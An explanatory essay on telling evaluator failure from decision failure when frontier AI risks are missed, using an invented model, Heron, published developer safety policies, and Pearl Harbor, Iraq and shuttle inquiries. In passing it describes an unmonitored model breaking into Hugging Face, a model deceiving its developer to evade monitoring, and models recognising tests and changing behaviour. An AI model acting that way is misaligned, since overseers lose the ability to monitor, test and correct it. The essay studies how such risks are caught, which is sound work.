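# Telling evaluator failure apart from decision failure when frontier AI risks are missed

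## What counts as a missed risk, and the steps from hazard to decision

Companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models) test them for dangerous properties before release, and often during training. A hazard is a property of a model, or of how people use it, that could cause serious harm, such as an ability to break into industrial control systems or a tendency to encourage delusions in vulnerable users. A developer has missed a risk when a hazard comes to light only after it has hurt someone or nearly done so, and the developer's process should have caught it earlier.

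When a risk is missed, the tests may have been unable to bring out the hazard, or the people in charge may have ignored the results, misread them or never asked for any. The question of which had happened came up when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, and again in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That explanation doesn't show where the fault lay, because a company can underestimate a model when its tests produce low scores, when someone misreads the scores or when nobody thinks to measure.

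Near misses count here because the developer's process failed even if luck prevented harm. Official definitions differ on this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some events that come before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

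### Tests, documents and the people behind them

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with safeguards in place. When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking test results to required safeguards or pauses. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and oversight arrangements among the features that developers' policies share. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary,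 although such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", a goal the company is still working towards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already follows much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, that is, that it has thought of the ways things could go wrong.

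One group usually tests a model and another approves it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

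Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Who does the testing is less certain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The company has since begun to introduce further checks on training runs. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article on the new guidelines, that for each safety case, a colleague who did not help write it must write a dissent looking for holes, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

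### The six steps

Because one group tests and another decides, knowledge of a hazard has to travel. Take an invented company, Larkfield, about to release an invented model, Heron. Left to work for a whole day with ordinary hacking tools, Heron can take over the pumps of a water utility. Nobody at Larkfield knows this yet. For the company to catch it before release, six things have to happen:

1. Someone with the authority to order the work asks whether Heron could attack utilities.
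2. Evaluators build a test for it, such as a mock utility network.
3. The test shows the hazard: Heron gets into the pumps.
4. The evaluators report the result to whoever approves the release.
5. That person understands what the result means.
6. That person acts on it, by delaying Heron, restricting it or adding safeguards that work.

Established risk management divides the process a little differently, into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows these stages. In risk management standards, "evaluation" means judging whether a risk is acceptable, whereas in AI it means the test itself. The paper sets aside reporting, which runs across all the stages, to keep its survey manageable. For diagnosing a missed risk, reporting needs to be a separate step, because a sound test result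 can fail to reach the person deciding.

Developers often use lists to decide in advance which hazards to consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A hazard outside such a list is considered only if somebody raises it unprompted, and a listed hazard may still go untested. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release suits many of those risks better than evaluation before it. It also notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In both areas, the company has identified the hazard but admits that its pre-release tests do not fully assess it.

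Whether a test shows the hazard depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. If Larkfield's evaluators stop Heron after two hours, they may accurately record that it failed to reach the pumps, but that result does not show what Heron can do in a day. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which is in tension with the first position because a lower bound cannot rule this out by itself. To conclude from a failed attempt that Heron cannot reach the pumps, Larkfield needs a further argument that its evaluators came close to Heron's full ability, or that the remaining gap is smaller than its safety margin.

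This problem also arises in practice. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities as a result. It had also recorded the limitation in its internal capability report, so decision-makers could at least discount the scores.

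Anthropic's policy provides some alternatives if the usual reporting channel is blocked in the later steps. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose among recipients, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. With that many readers, a finding is hard to lose before it reaches the chief executive, but only if the report includes it.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that the whole sequence can work. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Constantin reported that OpenAI then paused work on the model. After further tests, the company judged that Astra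 met the threshold and required stronger safeguards, a decision it explained in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. By OpenAI's own account, every step took place: the question was already on the list, tests produced a result, the result quickly reached decision-makers, they allowed for uncertainty in interpreting it, and the company acted. An unmonitored OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face, which is a good reason to diagnose each case separately instead of judging a company as a whole.

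### Where each failure sits

The same release of Heron can go wrong at any of the steps, and the name of the failure changes with the place.

| Step | What goes wrong at Larkfield | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Nobody in authority orders any work on attacks against utilities | Decision failure (failure to ask) |
| Building the test | Evaluators use a mock office network and assume that it stands in for a utility | Evaluator failure |
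| Showing the hazard | Evaluators stop Heron after two hours, when it needs a day | Evaluator failure |
| Reporting | Heron reaches the pumps, but the summary for the chief executive leaves this out | Reporting failure |
| Understanding | The chief executive reads "3 successes in 40 attempts" as harmless | Decision failure (evidence misread) |
| Acting | The chief executive grasps the result and brushes it aside to keep the launch date | Decision failure (evidence ignored) |

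An evaluator failure is a case in which the hazard lay within the scope of testing, but the tests could not show it or someone overstated what they could show. Overstatement counts as an evaluator failure even though it usually appears in a report. A reporting failure requires that evidence of the hazard existed somewhere in the organisation and did not reach the people deciding. Suppose that the evaluators test Heron for two hours and write that it "cannot compromise utility networks". This is an evaluator failure because Larkfield had no evidence of the hazard to pass on, only a weak test and a conclusion that the test could not support.

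Decision failure comes in two forms. In one, the people with authority have the evidence but ignore or misread it. In the other, failure to ask, they have no evidence because none of them called for the hazard to be examined. Failure to ask is easy to mistake for a fault in the tests, because either can leave the file without a warning. But if evaluators were told to examine biological weapons and did so competently, they did not fail, even though Heron turned out to be good at attacking pumps.

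Small changes in the story can change who is at fault. Suppose Larkfield's evaluators knew two hours was too short and requested the computing time for a day-long run, but the chief executive refused. The test is just as weak, but the chief executive is now at fault for turning down the chance to get the evidence.

### Accepted risks, and hazards out of reach

A release can lead to harm even when nobody missed a risk. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive reads that Heron can reach the pumps, has engineers restrict the relevant tools, gets an estimate of the remaining danger, decides that Heron's value to people defending such networks outweighs it, and approves the release. A month later an attacker gets around the restrictions. This was an accepted risk, because the company knew about the hazard, weighed it and chose to go ahead. The choice may have been terrible, and critics can say so,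 but better detection would not have changed it.

Developers' policies explicitly allow for such choices. Anthropic commits to explaining in its risk reports whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. In the scheme Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it begins any analysis. This order matters because a company that picks its criteria after seeing the result can make almost any result acceptable.

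A company has accepted evidence, rather than ignored it, if it weighed that evidence. Its acceptance covers only what it knew. If Larkfield had weighed only what Heron could do in two hours, the day-long attack would still be a missed risk, no matter how carefully the chief executive had signed off on the shorter one.

At the other extreme, some hazards could not be found by anyone using the methods of the day. Sidhu and colleagues observe that real-world use may produce failures that assessments before release cannot anticipate, through emergent behaviour, hostile attacks or unexpected uses. If Heron could reach the pumps only with a tool that another company invented six months later, no test at Larkfield would have shown it, so it makes little sense to say Larkfield should have caught it.

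Companies have a motive to put too much in this category. The standard has to be the methods available at the time, not the ones the company chose to use, and a day-long run was available. A gap in the methods does not excuse a false assurance either. If the evaluator writes "we have no way to test for this", the chief executive can still hold Heron back. OpenAI reports that it has similarly treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

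### Why the difference matters

Neither remedy can replace the other. Even a perfect day-long test would not help Larkfield if the chief executive would have ignored the result. If Larkfield instead adopted a strict rule against selling any model able to attack utilities but kept the two-hour test, the rule would never apply to Heron, because the test would still miss that ability. The rule could even do harm, since a company that has obeyed a strict rule is likely to feel safer than one that has no rule.

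OpenAI's changes in 2026 can be sorted in this way. After the Hugging Face breach, it made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, as Constantin reported. This gives the company a second chance to notice a hazard that the tests did not show. Monitoring does not help if nobody answers the alert, so under the company's guidelines the training run also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, as 卜 reported. The written dissent is aimed at claims that go beyond the evidence. The vetoes make it harder for one determined executive to push a run through, though a leader who has seen only the two-hour result for Heron has no particular reason to use a veto.

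A wrong diagnosis therefore wastes money and time and leaves the actual fault in place. It is also easy to make, because test results tend to be better recorded than conversations about them. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need the organisational record as well as the technical one, including who approved what and how staff were supposed to escalate concerns. An investigator who has only Larkfield's test logs will probably conclude that something was wrong with the tests.

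## How inquiries in other fields separated failed warning from failed response

Long before language models existed, government inquiries into surprise attacks and fatal accidents had to work out whether the people responsible for warning had missed the danger, or whether they had warned and someone with more authority had gone ahead anyway. Historians and sociologists who later reviewed these inquiries often placed the fault elsewhere, sometimes after reading the same testimony.

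### Pearl Harbor and the users of intelligence

When Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American intelligence could already read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that Washington had plenty of signals but far too much noise. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. Other people have blamed negligent officers in the Pacific, or a plot by President Roosevelt, ever since the attack.

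In the autumn of 1941, for instance, codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in other ports too, and officers in Washington could think of less alarming reasons for the request. People who know about the attack that followed read the message as a request for a list of targets.

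How much of the evidence looks like noise depends on what people are watching for. In the book's foreword, excerpted by the bookseller Powell's, the economist Thomas Schelling thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. On that view, part of the fault lies with whoever decides what to look for. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, revisited the Pearl Harbor attack with a model that revises probabilities as evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread. However, they built the model 75 years later, when knowing which fleet had gone silent and why made the task easier.

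In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders rather than from analysts who overlook data. Leaders often dismiss a correct estimate or misinterpret it. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that fighting might start soon. The army commander, Walter Short, took this as a warning about sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them easily, which also made them easy to bomb.

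Betts's evidence is probably skewed, because historians write much more about leaders who ignored correct warnings than about those who ignored mistaken ones. He also argued that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure because analysis and decisions influence each other, which could undermine any attempt to sort failures into the two kinds. An analyst who has seen a minister dismiss three gloomy estimates may write a milder fourth, which will then look like bad analysis.

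Still, investigators can find out how far a particular piece of knowledge got, even if several people share the blame for it going no further, and a company needs to know this before it changes anything.

Betts also thought most of the popular remedies, including devil's advocacy, were either impractical or a mixed blessing. This is relevant to OpenAI's new rule that a colleague must write a dissent for every safety case, because readers can easily discount a dissent that is required every time.

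### Iraq, where the inquiry could look at only one side

The American commission on Iraq's weapons reached nearly the opposite verdict from Betts. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had biological and probably chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found almost nothing of the kind. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. The commissioners blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to make clear how much rested on assumptions. The agencies had reported a danger that did not exist rather than missed a real one, but the fault still lay with the people doing the assessing.

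The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq goes through the evidence piece by piece, including the aluminium tubes that most agencies believed Iraq wanted for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story, and by then hardly any finding could have changed their minds.

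Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him surfaced inside the agencies after the October estimate, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from a speech to the United Nations. In the terms used for Larkfield, not telling Powell was a reporting failure inside a much larger evaluator failure.

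The commissioners considered what the agencies could fairly have known. They blamed analysts for accepting evidence whose flaws were visible at the time and for sounding more certain than they were, but blamed no one for suspecting Saddam Hussein or for failing to learn what he had confided to a handful of advisers.

The commissioners disclosed that they had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so Iraq is a weaker counterexample to Betts than it looks. They reported finding no evidence of political pressure on the agencies, and said that analysts uniformly denied having bent a judgement because of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, complained that nobody could tell whether policymakers should push the agencies more, as the commission recommended, or whether the White House had already pushed too much. These gaps do not affect the findings about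 the tubes, but the commission's silence about how policymakers used the estimate is no evidence that they behaved well.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal.

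Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had tried to stop the launch the evening before. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat". Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that their arguments were having no effect. At about 11 pm, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch.

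The Rogers Commission concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that Thiokol's managers dropped their objections to the launch at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the man who gave the final order, testified that they had never heard of those objections. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at Marshall, confirmed that he had decided not to pass them up. The managers on the call were therefore responsible for a decision failure, while their superiors were affected by a reporting failure. The commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the call.

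The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) weighs these faults differently. It agrees that Marshall should have passed the warning on, but traces the accident to several years of poor technical decisions. Information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, including in at least one detailed briefing at headquarters, and nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. If the committee was right, passing the warning on might have saved the crew that morning without making the joint any safer.

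The tests also had faults. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, though its designers had expected it to close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, thought the design "completely unacceptable" and said so in a 1979 memo. The Rogers Commission could find no reply to it. In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale firings at 40 to 90°F, which NASA did not carry out before the first shuttle flight. Even those tests would not have covered the conditions on the morning of Challenger's last launch, which was much colder than 40°F.

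The flight data were also easy to misread. During the teleconference, someone noted that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold seemed to explain little. The Rogers Commission later plotted temperature for the damaged flights alone, and then for all flights. The first plot shows no obvious pattern, but the second clearly links damage to cold, since all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

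The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of why competent people kept flying the shuttle in her 1996 book on the launch decision, which the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance discusses in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She called it the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers found damage they had not predicted, analysed it, and concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety. After the shuttle returned safely, they came to expect that amount of damage and judged the next, worse case against the new baseline.

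The Rogers commissioners had also noticed this drift, writing that NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the damage they considered acceptable. But they treated it as a failure to heed warnings, whereas Vaughan treated it as how the team came to sincerely believe the joint was safe. A veto might stop a manager from overriding a warning he understands, but it does little when the whole team shares that belief.

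*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's own history of the Marshall centre, tends to support Vaughan's account. It argues that the 1986 investigations tended to judge earlier events with hindsight, and that managers had studied the joint and concluded that it was not hazardous. This argument rests partly on interviews with people the commission had blamed, who had an obvious reason to remember events that way. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reports that Marshall officials still defended the launch process after testifying. However, documents from before the accident also record the managers' confidence in the joint.

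Vaughan's account fits the long history better than it fits the evening before the launch, when the engineers said outright that the cold was beyond their experience. But Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, which made it weak by the standards of the people on the call. Lund testified that his team, which normally had to prove that the motor would work, had slipped into trying to prove that it would not.

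The officials who approved the launch did not know that the booster manager had waived a launch constraint on the joint six times in a row, and nobody had assessed how the joint would behave at 26°F with enough test results to settle the question. The records can still make this look like an accepted risk, because they include those waivers and NASA's listing of the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

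### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and struck its left wing soon after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. They tried several times, through different channels, to have the US military photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and stopped the request. The engineers then had to show a mandatory need for images, which was hard because they could not see the damage without them. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

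This is close to a failure to ask, because many people wanted the pictures but nobody with the authority to order them did so. It resembles the version of Larkfield in which the evaluators request a day-long run and the chief executive refuses. There was also some evaluator failure, since engineers estimated the damage with a software model calibrated on far smaller debris.

The burden of proof shifted in both shuttle cases and in the Iraq case. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail, Columbia's engineers had to prove that they needed to look, and the analysts assessing Iraq wanted proof that the weapons did not exist. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had still not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident, despite the changes it had made since 1986. A British review later found similar organisational causes behind the loss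 of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

### Warnings that build up

The British sociologist Barry Turner described such histories before either shuttle accident. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based largely on British inquiry reports, he proposed that a disaster has an incubation period. Events that contradict accepted beliefs about danger accumulate, and people overlook them or explain them away, until one event makes the old beliefs impossible to hold. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where local officials wrote to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger from a tip of coal waste above the village school. In 1966 the tip slid onto the school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

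In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply Turner's and Vaughan's ideas to that year's AI incidents. They claim only a resemblance, not a causal test, and point out that their cases came to light through disclosure. Turner's method has a related weakness, because an inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards. Most organisations have probably ignored many warnings that nobody will examine unless something goes wrong.

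### Judging after the event

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured part of this distortion, known as hindsight bias, in 1975. His participants read about an unfamiliar episode, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how it ended, and each of the other groups read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In a further experiment, participants who were asked to answer as if they did not know the ending could not put it aside.

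Outcome bias is a separate problem. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions in which the odds were already known. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the patient dies. The students rated the decision as better when the patient lived, even though they had all the information the physician had. Those whom the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

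Both effects have been replicated recently with much larger samples. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with about 900 people, and Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with about 700. Participants read short descriptions, whereas investigators spend months on an inquiry, so the size of the effects on real investigators is uncertain. The WMD commissioners admitted that hindsight was an occupational hazard, but Fischhoff's results suggest that knowing about hindsight bias gives little protection against it.

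When an AI risk is missed, hindsight bias makes the danger look obvious, so the tests seem careless or the managers blind. Outcome bias makes a decision to accept the risk seem reckless because it turned out badly. An outcome can still be good evidence of how dangerous something was. Readers of Baron and Hershey's example learned nothing from the death because they already knew the odds. Engineers learned a great deal about cold seals from the loss of Challenger, but it is a mistake to assume that people should have known it the day before.

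### What carries over to AI

Dated records are the easiest practice to carry over to AI. On the eve of the Challenger launch, two Marshall managers on the same early call heard different things. Judson Lovingood heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while Reinartz heard it raise some questions. Thiokol faxed its charts before the second call, so investigators did not have to rely on memory alone for the whole evening. An AI developer can keep equivalent records, such as the model version, the length of the run, the summary sent to management and the time someone opened it.

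The WMD commissioners asked which weaknesses in the evidence were knowable at the time, and excused the agencies for missing secrets that almost nobody could have obtained. Larkfield's two-hour test has to meet the same standard.

Standards for the tests themselves are much harder to borrow. Ray and Miller could call the joint unacceptable because Thiokol's contract required seals that engineers could verify, and because industry and government had accepted practices for O-rings. AI has few such standards, and no comparable rule sets how many hours Heron's evaluators should let it run or how much effort they should put into drawing out its abilities. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a rubber seal behaves the same way on a test stand as in flight if the conditions match. An inquiry into Larkfield would have to settle what counted as a competent test in the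 month of the release before deciding whether the evaluators had run one.

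## Criteria for placing the failure

An inquiry into Larkfield would need questions that apply to any missed risk, from OpenAI's GPT-4o update to the Hugging Face breach. The five questions below follow the six steps from hazard to decision and draw on the older inquiries, especially the WMD commissioners' question of what people could have known at the time. No regulator or standards body has adopted them in this form.

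1. Did anyone with authority ask about the hazard, or did a rule require someone to examine it?
2. Could a competent test of that date have shown it?
3. Did the test show it, or did the evaluators overstate how far the test could reach?
4. Did the result reach the person deciding?
5. Did that person depart from a rule set beforehand, or from what the evidence supported?

Investigators should answer all five questions even if the first answer already points to a failure, because a company can fail at several steps at once. Some answers will be "unknown". If Larkfield never kept minutes, the lack of a written warning is weak evidence that nobody gave one. It is stronger evidence if Larkfield always kept them.

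### The evidence for each answer

Investigators can settle whether anyone asked about attacks on utilities by finding a dated test plan, a message ordering the work, or a version of Larkfield's safety policy, in force before the release, that required such tests. If they find none of these, the verdict is a failure to ask, though an order that turns up later would overturn it. An order from the chief executive to examine "cyber attacks on infrastructure" would cover water pumps, because any competent evaluator would think of utilities. An order to "make sure Heron is safe" would be too vague to cover them, since nobody can test for everything. If the policy made the evaluators responsible for testing attacks on infrastructure, the fault is theirs, even if no executive mentioned the subject.

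The best evidence on the second question is a rerun of the evaluation. Larkfield gives the exact version of Heron to evaluators who have not heard about the pumps, with the original instructions and only the tools available at the time. Evaluators who already know what Heron did will find the behavior far more easily, which is another form of hindsight bias. If Larkfield has deleted that version, investigators can look for comparable tests in system cards and papers from before the release. A rerun that finds the behavior only with a prompting method published three months later counts against concluding that anyone failed.

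*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind when it gives the same reading for a failing system as for a healthy one. The blindness is "incidental" if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measurement, and "structural" if no use of those signals could reveal it. The blindness caused by Larkfield's two-hour limit is incidental, because a day-long run would have shown the hazard.

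The boundary depends on which methods count as available. One of Bajaj's examples is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training models. The bug corrupted training runs while every measurement looked normal. Bajaj calls this blindness structural because nothing measured during training could have exposed the bug. But a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. That method was available at the time, so this blindness would count as incidental for the purpose of placing the failure.

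For the third question, investigators need the raw logs, which record how long Heron ran, which tools it used, and how each attempt ended. Scoring is part of the test, so if Heron reached the pumps once and an automatic grader marked the attempt as a failure, the test did not show the hazard, even though the logs on Larkfield's servers contained the proof. Investigators then compare the logs with the evaluators' written conclusion to check whether two hours of testing could support it. An email in which the chief executive refused a longer run would clear the evaluators of blame for the short test, but not for an overstated conclusion.

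Whether the result reached the chief executive depends on the summary Larkfield's staff sent and when the chief executive opened it. A finding on page 190 of an appendix has not reached anyone in practice. Minutes of a meeting at which someone described the finding aloud would count against a reporting failure. So would proof that the chief executive had told staff to keep bad news out of summaries, since the fault would then be the chief executive's. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records of approvals and escalation, as well as registers of the risks they have assumed.

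The last question has two parts because a broken rule is much easier to prove than a bad judgement. To prove that a release broke a rule, investigators need the policy in force on the day of the release and the dated approval. If Larkfield had promised not to release any model that reached a control system even once, and Heron did so three times, the release broke the rule. If Larkfield loosened the rule after seeing the result, the original version still applies. If there was no rule, investigators have to work out what the evidence supported. A pre-release memo in which the chief executive weighed the danger to the pumps would count against a missed risk of any kind, because Larkfield would then have accepted the risk.

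Aviation investigators make a similar division. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) separates errors, which people make while following the rules, from violations, in which they deliberately break them. Some violations are routine, like driving slightly over the speed limit, and supervisors tolerate them. When investigators find a routine violation, they should look higher in the organization for whoever was not enforcing the rule. If Larkfield had waived its rule for each of its last four models, the executive who waived it for Heron was following a custom, and the inquiry should ask who allowed that custom to develop.

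### One release, four verdicts

The answer to the last question often depends on how good the test was, as measured by its sensitivity (the share of hazardous models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless models it flags). The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that 5% of models like Heron are hazardous, and that Larkfield's test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are hazardous. The test flags 30 of them and passes the other 20. It also passes 855 of the 950 harmless models. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are hazardous, a risk of about 2.3%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the test passes only 5 hazardous models, and the risk after a pass falls to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%.

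Larkfield decided beforehand that it would tolerate a risk of 1%. Heron passes its test, Larkfield releases it, and it attacks a water utility. The verdict depends on the test's true sensitivity and on who knew it:

- The chief executive knew that the sensitivity was 60%. This is a decision failure, because the remaining risk was more than twice what Larkfield tolerated.
- The sensitivity was 60%, but the evaluators wrongly reported 90%. This is an evaluator failure, since the chief executive had every reason to think the risk was 0.6%.
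- The sensitivity was 60% and nobody in authority wanted to know the figure. This is a failure to ask, even though Larkfield ran a test and Heron passed it.
- The sensitivity really was 90%. Larkfield had bad luck. A process that tolerates a 1% risk will sometimes release a hazardous model, and this isn't a missed risk unless the 1% was itself somebody's mistake.

From outside the company, the four cases look the same. A hazardous model passed a test, and harm followed.

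The 5% base rate matters as much as the test's sensitivity and is much harder to measure. If only 2% of such models are hazardous, even the weaker test leaves a risk of about 0.9%, which Larkfield would tolerate. A chief executive accused of ignoring the test's 60% sensitivity could then reply that they had thought the danger unlikely before the test. Only an estimate written down beforehand could show whether they really believed that.

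An evaluator who reports 90% sensitivity may also be wrong without being careless. Evaluators measure sensitivity on models they already know are hazardous, perhaps because they trained them to be, and they may have only ten. A test with a true sensitivity of 60% will flag at least nine of the ten about one time in twenty. Evaluators who get this lucky result report it honestly if they say the test caught nine of their ten trial models, but they overstate what they know if they say only that its sensitivity is 90%.

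The same arithmetic explains why executives find alarms easy to dismiss. The weaker test flags 30 hazardous models and 95 harmless ones, so a chief executive who says that most alarms are false is right. But releasing a flagged model still carries a risk of about 24%, in a company that tolerates 1%.

### Which repair would catch more

A second calculation, also illustrative, covers the whole path from question to action. Suppose that Heron is hazardous. The chance that someone asks about the hazard is 0.9. If someone asks, the chance that the test shows it is 0.6. If the test shows it, the chance that the result reaches the chief executive is 0.9, and the chance that the chief executive then understands it and acts is 0.5. Larkfield catches the hazard only if all four things happen:

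0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.243, or about 24%.

Raising the test's figure from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the chance of a catch to about 36%. Raising the chief executive's from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it to about 44%. Even a perfect test would give only about 40% if nothing else changed, since half of the results that arrive would still lead to no action. Making both improvements gives about 66%.

Past cases could easily mislead Larkfield about which step is most likely to fail. Out of 1,000 hazardous models, it would fail to ask about 100. Its test would miss 360 of the remaining 900, its staff would not pass on 54 results, and its chief executive would fail to act on 243 of the 486 that arrived. The chief executive therefore fails more often than the test, at 50% compared with 40%. But anyone who sorted the 757 misses by the first step that failed would attribute 48% to the test and only 32% to the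 chief executive, because fewer cases reach the chief executive. They would probably then recommend better tests.

The sums hold only if Larkfield can improve one link without changing the others, which is doubtful. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly lost the argument partly because he could not put a number on his concern, so a better test might also have made action more likely. Decisions can affect evaluation too, since an analyst may soften a fourth warning after a minister has dismissed three. Larkfield can also improve its testing more easily than its decisions, because it can buy a longer test run next week but cannot buy a chief executive's willingness to listen.

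### When either failure would have been enough

The test missed 360 hazardous models, and a perfect test would have prevented the release of 162 of them. Larkfield's staff would have reported 90% of the extra results, and the chief executive would have acted on half of those reports. The company would have released the other 198 models anyway.

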